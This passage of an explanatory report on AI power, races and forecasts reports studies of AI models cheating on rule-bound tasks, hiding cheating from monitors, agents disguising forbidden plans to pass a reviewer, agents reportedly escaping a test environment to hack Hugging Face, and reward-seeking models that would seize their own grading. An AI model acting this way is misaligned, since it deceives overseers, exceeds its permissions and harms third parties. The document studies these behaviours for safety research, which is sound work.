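These differences are encouraging for anyone who hopes to own an obedient AI. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models in the world and cheated least, so greater ability doesn't have to mean less obedience. But even a model that rarely cheats is likely to do so eventually if it does enough tasks. If each task carried an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, an agent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

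Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found higher rates in July, when it tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. A second AI system reviewed each model's actions and flagged violations. According to a Chinese report, Zhidongxi's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. The models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked. In one faulty exercise that was impossible to complete properly, a model kept looking for a workaround until it ran code on the open internet and set off a security alarm.

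AISI treats its figures as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases. A model that hid its cheating better would appear to cheat less, so a good result from a very capable model is harder to trust. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also reports the institute's warning that stronger models could do more harm even if they cheated no more often.

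None of this shows that the models seek power. Most of the cheating was a shortcut to finishing the job, and AISI says it doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Still, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes settings. There is some evidence for this view. The Ukrainian article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

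### Whom a model tries to please

A model may rarely cheat because its goal is to do the task properly, or because its goal is a high score and it predicts that cheating would lower its score. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the behaviour that developers intended. A superintelligence of the second kind might behave well only while someone could grade its work.

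Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell these models apart. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers made two copies of OpenAI's o3 from each of several stages of one such training run, which included no safety training. They then trained the copies on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy in each pair learned that graders reward a certain coding style while users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse.

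The researchers then compared how often the two copies used the first style. The "grader gap" was the difference in percentage points, so if one copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the researchers set other authorities against each other and left the grader out, the gap stayed small. As a check, they measured a different model before and after training that taught it to cheat, and its gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

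The same thing happened in an exercise on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The late version of o3's beliefs about whether graders reward honesty or results strongly affected whether it kept its promise, while the early version's beliefs had much less effect.

The experiment shows that a very common training method can push models in this direction, and Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies use the method more. The finding also makes Gray Swan's low scores less reassuring. It doesn't show that current products behave this way, because OpenAI released o3 in 2025 and the tested versions lacked the safety training that customers' models receive.

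A reward-seeking AI would serve an elite poorly because it would pursue its reward rather than the interests of any person. Someone who controlled the grading could direct it only until it was able to take over the grading itself, since it could then get its reward without obeying them.

A member of the elite might be able to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some unintended motives, especially reward-seeking, may take few resources to satisfy. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill proposes training AIs to dislike risk, so that a misaligned one would take a modest, certain payment rather than gamble on a rebellion. Suppose an AI's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share of the world's resources, and a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing.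 A guaranteed 1 per cent would then give it a tenth of the satisfaction of owning everything, so it should accept the payment if its chance of winning is below 10 per cent. An AI that didn't mind risk would accept only if its chance was below 1 per cent. Such deals look most useful with AIs that are dangerous but not yet sure they would win. A superintelligence that was nearly certain to win would accept only if the payment gave it everything it wanted and it trusted people to keep paying.

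### Using AI to make AI obedient

Kraus thinks perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that AI might help people spot problems, but that spotting a problem doesn't fix it.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI can fix some alignment failures. They studied ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small models that anyone can download. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, devised training methods and tested them. Each trial allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results, including on a test the agents never saw, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the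 model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven, because the 28 humans, who had experience in AI safety, submitted ideas without being able to test and improve them, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

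A smaller trial is more relevant to superintelligence, because in it an AI corrected one slightly stronger than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version's alignment score reached 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the two models were almost equal in general ability, so the result is only weak evidence about supervising a vastly more intelligent AI.

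Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a luckier score. Some agents tried to disguise forbidden plans to get them past the program that reviewed them. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but the researchers warn that a more determined reward-seeking agent could manipulate the evaluation itself.

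All ten failures had tests that gave a clear score, but no such test exists for whether a future system would stay obedient once it was strong enough to refuse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could convince their human colleagues that a dangerous system was safe, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that AI can only find problems, but not Yudkowsky and Soares's more important claim that people couldn't tell which solutions would work on a superintelligence.

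### Whom the companies want their models to obey

Even perfect alignment would help a particular billionaire only if developers aligned the system with her interests. Two leading companies have published the rules they train their models to follow, and neither set requires personal loyalty to anyone.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but not blindly. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight of AI above even its own moral judgement, so Claude may refuse to take part in something but may not lie, sabotage the work, or resist shutdown and retraining.

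Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions for Claude, including one against helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the person is gaining it by fair means, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

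The chain of command in the late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's fixed rules first and developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life, and says that humanity should control how people use AI. Models must not treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself, gather resources for themselves or evade shutdown. Most of the wording about political power is a commitment by OpenAI, which restrains the company less directly than an instruction for models to disobey it would.

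If training made models follow these rules reliably, a company head could grow very rich by selling the models' services but couldn't order them to make him a dictator. That would favour the broad-gain view. But the companies wrote the rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-purpose models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A model that won't resist retraining can't stop its maker from training a more compliant successor. Its refusal would still be useful, because anyone plotting to seize power would have to train the successor without its help, and their colleagues might notice.

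### How long a lead lasts

A small group would find it hard to keep AI to itself if rivals could soon copy it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models that companies sell only as a service. He put the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. The gap may be wider in the skills that matter most in a struggle for power, such as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

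Prices are falling quickly too. In September, Epoch AI calculated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and less than $500 in three. The fall was much steeper in one of Epoch's examples, where the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science went from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

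Cheap access to last year's AI does little to help someone compete against this year's. Rich buyers also benefit from the lower price, since the same budget runs 13 times as many copies. Falling prices therefore do much more to spread the benefits of AI in medicine or education, where a fixed level of ability is enough, than to spread power.

A lead of a few months could also become much larger. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI does all AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in a single year. A three-month lead would then equal nine to 15 months of progress at today's pace. If the field made ten years of progress in a year, the same lead would equal two and a half years. A group that used such a lead to seize power could stop its rivals from ever catching up.

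Comparisons between products also leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was too good at hacking. The company released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Most people therefore waited about two months for most of its abilities, and longer for the dangerous ones. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In October an internal Anthropic model overturned two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. Employees of these companies evidently work with AI that outsiders cannot buy, though the companies have been publishing some of its best results.

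Wider access to AI models would make a monopoly harder but would not make the models more obedient. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests, and anyone who downloads such a model can train away its safeguards. Keeping the best systems inside a few companies avoids that danger, but Gray Swan tests models when companies release them, so its tracker would give no warning about a model that a company kept for itself.

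## How beliefs about AI futures can change them

Whether a company keeps a powerful model to itself, or trains it at all, depends partly on what its leaders expect other companies to do. Forecasts about AI can therefore affect what happens. A gloomy forecast might frighten people into preventing a disaster, or lead them to take what they can get before it comes.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

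A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. The American sociologist Robert Merton illustrated the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, and much of its money is available at short notice. Then a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their savings, and as the queues grow, more people panic and join them. No bank can repay everyone at once, because banks lend out much of the money. Within two days the Last National Bank is insolvent, although it would have survived for years if nobody had believed the rumour.

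In Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the original belief is false. People easily forget this afterwards, when whoever spread the rumour can point to the collapse as proof that he was right. A prediction of AI doom would be self-fulfilling only if people could have avoided the disaster and the prediction led them to cause it or to stop trying to prevent it. If somebody was bound to build a superintelligence and it was bound to kill everyone, the prediction would have been correct from the start.

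Merton also described two countries whose leaders think war between them is inevitable. Each side arms itself in response to the other, calls its own moves defensive and the other's offensive, and so helps bring on the war both expected.

Merton's main example was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions because they thought black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and most jobs, thousands of black workers accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the prejudice. In industries where unions later admitted black workers, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. Merton concluded that such a circle breaks only when people give up the belief that started it, and he doubted that educational campaigns alone could achieve this.

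A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 60 per cent if governments do nothing and 10 per cent if they act, and that they act only when forecasters put the chance above 50 per cent. Any published forecast above 50 per cent then lowers the chance to 10 per cent, and any other leaves it at 60 per cent, so no published forecast can be right.

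Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions for this reason. A forecast such as "sixty per cent if governments do nothing, 10 per cent if they act" stays accurate however people respond. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in September 2026 that people could lose control of AI "if we do not act".

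### Three kinds of pessimism

Pessimists about AI disagree about who will lose and whether anyone can prevent it, and these beliefs give them very different reasons to act.

Someone who thinks only a few people will win has a reason to try to be one of them. People who rush to join AI companies to escape the permanent underclass help build the machines they fear, and seeing them do so makes others more anxious to follow. They resemble Merton's depositors, although each makes little difference because the company could usually hire someone else.

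Someone who thinks no one will win has much less reason to compete. A large shareholding is worth little if machines will end up with everything, and expected utility calculations imply that a rich person who only wants more consumption should refuse even small risks of death.

Fatalism is the belief that nothing can be done, and it can accompany either of the other two beliefs. A woman who thinks a Singularity would ruin everyone, but that governments could prevent it by treaty, should campaign for the treaty. If she instead thinks governments are powerless to prevent it, she might as well take the job and enjoy the salary. Fernando Borretti's account of rival states encourages fatalism because he argues that competition would push humans out of power even if no leader wanted that.

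### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how much can depend on such beliefs. Two AI developers each choose either to pace, going slowly enough to make each system safe, or to race. The invented numbers show what a developer gets from each combination of choices.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer paces | 4 | 0 |
| This developer races | 3 | 1 |

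Let *q* be the chance that the other developer paces. The average payoff is 4*q* for pacing and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, for racing. Pacing is therefore better only if *q* is more than one half. For example, pacing averages 2.4 and racing 2.2 when *q* is 60 per cent, but pacing averages 1.6 and racing 1.8 when it is 40 per cent.

Both developers would rather have 4 than 1, and the technology doesn't prevent them from getting it. But if each thinks the other is only 40 per cent likely to pace, both will race. Their distrust, like the rumour at the bank, brings about what they suspected, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

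If the lone racer's prize rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is always 1 more than pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the real companies. Trust can't solve this version of the game, but a law that penalized racing by more than 1 would make pacing the best choice however suspicious the developers were.

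The no-winner view changes the payoffs more. If any race ruins everyone, racing is always worth 0 and pacing is worth 4*q*, so pacing is never worse. But a developer who is sure that the other will race gets 0 either way and has no reason to pace. If racing also brought a few good years worth 0.4 before the end, he would pace only if he thought the other was more than 10 per cent likely to do the same. That is far less trust than the original game requires, but a fatalist might not have even that much.

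Few company heads are certain that a race would end in ruin. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* gives Dario Amodei's estimate of a catastrophe as 25 per cent and Elon Musk's as 20 per cent. Let *r* be the chance that a race ruins both developers, whether one races or both do, and keep the prize of 5. Pacing is then better if

*q* > (1 − *r*)/(4*r*)

| Chance that a race ruins both | Pacing is better if the other's chance of pacing is above |
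|---|---|
| 10% | Never better |
| 20% | Never better |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 3% |

The thresholds would change with different payoffs, so we can't infer from the table what Musk or Amodei ought to do. But it shows that a developer can seriously fear a catastrophe and still find it rational to race, as long as he distrusts his rivals.

Announcing an intention to pace may not help much either. In the original game, a developer gains if the other paces, whether he himself paces (4 instead of 0) or races (3 instead of 1). He would therefore promise to pace even if he meant to race. A delay that requires him to give something up, or an inspector inside his company, is much better evidence that he intends to pace.

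### How rivalry erodes safety

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus *s* is highest finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

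A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of finishing first by ε/μ, and coming first instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

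*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if that is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
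| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make an AI race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to. Inspectors can build trust by confirming that a company keeps its promises, but they might add to the danger if they also revealed how close the rivals were. They could avoid most of this problem by reporting on safety but not on capability.

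Beliefs about who will gain from AI affect enmity. If developers held the broad-gain view, they would care little about who came first, and in the model each would take every precaution. The elite-gain view pushes enmity towards 1, because a developer who expects the winner to take everything will see a rival's success as a personal disaster. The no-winner view doesn't fit the model, since Armstrong and colleagues assume that a sufficiently careful winner gets a good result. If even perfect precautions couldn't lead to a good result, no team would have a reason to enter the race.

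### Whether anyone can win

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander questions how much it matters to develop AI first. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has it. Cars and computers spread similarly. Alexander thinks being first would be decisive only if AI crossed some threshold and then improved itself almost overnight, and that people would almost certainly lose control of such an AI. He therefore objects to people who dismiss alignment because they see AI as just another technology, yet insist on beating China to it.

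That is a good objection to anyone who holds both opinions, but it leaves out the possibilities between a technology like electricity and an overnight intelligence explosion. If AI took over AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into the equivalent of a few years. Alexander himself notes that America's brief monopoly on nuclear weapons was enough to win a war. The payoff for racing alone might well be 5 without being infinite, and officials who believe it is 5 will act on that belief.

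The Trump administration has reasoned this way. Axios quoted a Treasury remark that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If Chinese officials think the same about Americans, the two governments are in the position of Merton's two countries. But China might also have its own reasons to continue, in which case the Treasury's belief would be true without having influenced China. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

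### Sleepwalkers and fatalists

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in 2016 that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster, a tendency he called "sleepwalk bias". Karl Marx, for example, assumed that the ruling classes would do nothing to head off a revolution. Before the year 2000, some people expected computers everywhere to fail because old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, but programmers fixed the important programs in time. Schubert suggested that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. He also thought that people confuse predicting a disaster with warning of what will happen unless somebody acts.

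But he saw a drawback in explicitly conditional warnings. Everyone assumes somebody will act, so a warning of "disaster if nobody acts" alarms no one. A flat prediction of disaster is more likely to make people act, even if their actions then prove it wrong.

Schubert's argument helps answer James Lewis, who dismissed talk of AI as an existential threat in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Lewis listed earlier predictions that failed, such as a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine. But plant breeders and governments greatly increased harvests in those years, so the failed prediction doesn't show whether the danger was real. Lewis is still right that many forecasts of doom were mistaken.

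Readers of Schubert's essay gave counterexamples, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change, all of which came after many warnings. Nobody has a representative sample of past warnings, so nobody knows how strong the bias is or whether it is typical. Schubert offered the bias only as one reason to be somewhat less worried, and he added that optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves by making people careless.

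The no-winner view is open to this criticism wherever it assumes that people will do nothing as they see their influence disappear. Séb Krier's point that the outcome depends on how people respond is strongest against slow economic scenarios, which leave time for laws and elections. It is weaker against a race, because two developers in a prisoner's dilemma may both understand and dislike where they are heading and still be unable to stop the race alone.

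### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

Some critics think AI companies profit from the belief that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, points out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn about AI while building it, and calls this "politics masked as predictions". He argues that their warnings make the companies look like reluctant guardians of humanity who need enormous investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, he says, the public focuses less on existing harms, such as software that dictates warehouse workers' every movement.

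Altman's own reasoning gives this criticism some support. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In the game's terms, they raced because they were sure that someone else would. Google gained a serious rival, and in 2021 former OpenAI employees founded another, Anthropic. Their fear of AI had helped make the race more crowded, although Google was already working hard on AI and others might have joined in any case.

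Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he never saw AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. He hoped that a careful company could start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

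If he is right, good practice attracts talented staff, which makes careful pacing less of a sacrifice. But his belief that AI is dangerous also gave him a reason to start a company that is now among the leaders in the AI race.

A pessimist can also try to stop the companies altogether. Truthdig published a bleak forecast in which an elite uploads its minds to computers and leaves everyone else behind, followed by an appeal to boycott AI, join protests and call politicians while there is still time. Karpf (2026) likewise argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

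### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, many of the people building AI publicly asked for help slowing it down. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international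 effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, which is what people who thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter urging the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Pachocki went further than the July statement, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its systems at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

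Then, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the July break-in had shown a large group of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He argued that an extra year or two would now be extremely useful.

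He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on common limits with government support, and their governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

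David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true, and it would be a sufficient answer if the companies only lacked trust in each other, but it is a poor answer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone loses. Amodei adds that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government help.

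Karpf agreed with him that an unregulated race was dangerous, but thought that the head of the company currently winning it shouldn't decide how fast everyone else may go.

On 29 September the White House brought technology leaders together. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Because the agreement is voluntary, it adds no penalty for racing and leaves the incentives to race roughly unchanged.

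In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for limits on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. VandeHei and Allen quote their warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". This is very close to Anthony Aguirre's argument that no owner could control a superintelligence, and Altman and Brockman would be among the owners. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would serve the established companies.

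### Why conduct cannot settle the question

Fear of a future without winners can't by itself explain why these people changed course in 2026 and tried to prevent it. Altman was already worried in 2015, when he helped to start a new competitor, and Amodei had been working on AI's risks since 2016. Their fear may have grown, but the break-in and the faster progress might also have persuaded people who had never given the long-term future much thought.

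Another explanation is financial. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's June appeal came days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The essay of 30 November came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the shares rose about 8 per cent that morning. A leading company can also benefit from a rule that slows everyone down, because it keeps its lead for longer. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power was about to change hands in Washington and calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expected regulation anyway would want to help write it.

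Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require, though a company that distrusts its rivals would naturally accept a longer wait if they had to wait too.

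Even a sincere belief may not cause someone's actions. Amodei could fear a catastrophe and still have ordered the same delay because customers or employees demanded better security. To separate the effect of belief from everything else that changed in 2026, researchers would need to compare companies in similar positions whose leaders expected different futures. No such comparison is available, because there are only a handful of leading companies and they all react to the same events and to one another. Experimenters can come closer by giving different forecasts to randomly chosen people, or to AI models, and measuring what they do next.

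## Measured effects of pessimism on AI models and on people

Researchers can test the effects of pessimistic writing on AI by training two copies of a model on the same text and adding thousands of stories about treacherous machines to one copy's training data. To test the effects on people, they can show frightening headlines to some volunteers and harmless ones to others. Such experiments suggest that gloomy writing itself has effects, though the clearest are in small models and in what people say they worry about.

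### How stories could shape a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet. To predict well, it has to learn how different characters tend to behave, including the AIs in science fiction and in essays about AI risk. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it good answers or reward it for giving them. The worry is that in a situation post-training didn't cover, such as a scene where engineers are about to switch off an AI, the model may continue the way such scenes usually go in the text it learned from.

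Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* in March 2025. He proposed remedies that included giving more weight to examples of AIs behaving well and controlling what a model associates with itself. He described the danger as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

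If stories about hostile AI made models hostile, that would be an unusual self-fulfilling prophecy, because nobody would have to believe it. Merton's depositors made their bank fail by acting on their fear that it would, but a model could act out a story about hostile AI without fearing anything, and the author may have written the story as a warning.

An Anthropic experiment from 2025 showed that training a model on articles about AI cheating can make it cheat more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, describes the experiment in a reply to people who think such scenarios are dangerous. Anthropic's researchers trained versions of Claude on two sets of invented articles. In one set, Claude constantly cheated to get its reward, and in the other it never did. The version trained on the first set cheated more on a difficult task. Its cheating fell sharply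 after any post-training that dealt with behaviour, even a simple kind. The articles were also about Claude by name, and the researchers trained the model on them in concentrated form after pretraining, which is not how models are trained on science fiction.

### Training models from scratch

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test on pretraining itself. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by commercial standards. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text that had been filtered to remove documents about AI and sinister machines such as HAL 9000, roughly 9 per cent of the pretraining text. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented research papers, news articles and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These additions made up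 about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs always chose badly in one model's added documents and always chose well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers kept them out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

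The table gives the share of the 2,671 questions on which each model picked the misaligned answer. For the right-hand column, the researchers also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI during training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
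| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 9% |

The 45 per cent for ordinary text is slightly below the 50 per cent expected from random choice. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position on the list. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so choosing by position alone would give a score of exactly 50 per cent. Some of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent may therefore come from this tendency rather than from depictions of villainous machines.

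Bad examples spread throughout training had a modest effect at first, and none on the textbook questions, where the rate was 40 per cent with or without them. After post-training, the model that had learned from them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to target. Bad examples did lasting harm only when they were concentrated near the end. Gloomy essays on the internet are scattered among other text, so they more closely resemble the spread-out examples, which did no lasting harm.

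Good examples helped a lot, far more than removing text about AI did. They also cut the rate of misaligned answers on the textbook questions from 40 to 6 per cent. But these examples closely resembled the test, and more general fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. Ordinary training can also keep that rate low. OLMo 2, a public model of about the same size that never saw the invented documents, picked the misaligned answer only 8 per cent of the time under the same instructions.

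The researchers had the resources for only one run of each model, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly might also still behave badly when it has a long task and access to real tools.

### What larger models did

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then practised mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have obscured differences between the versions.

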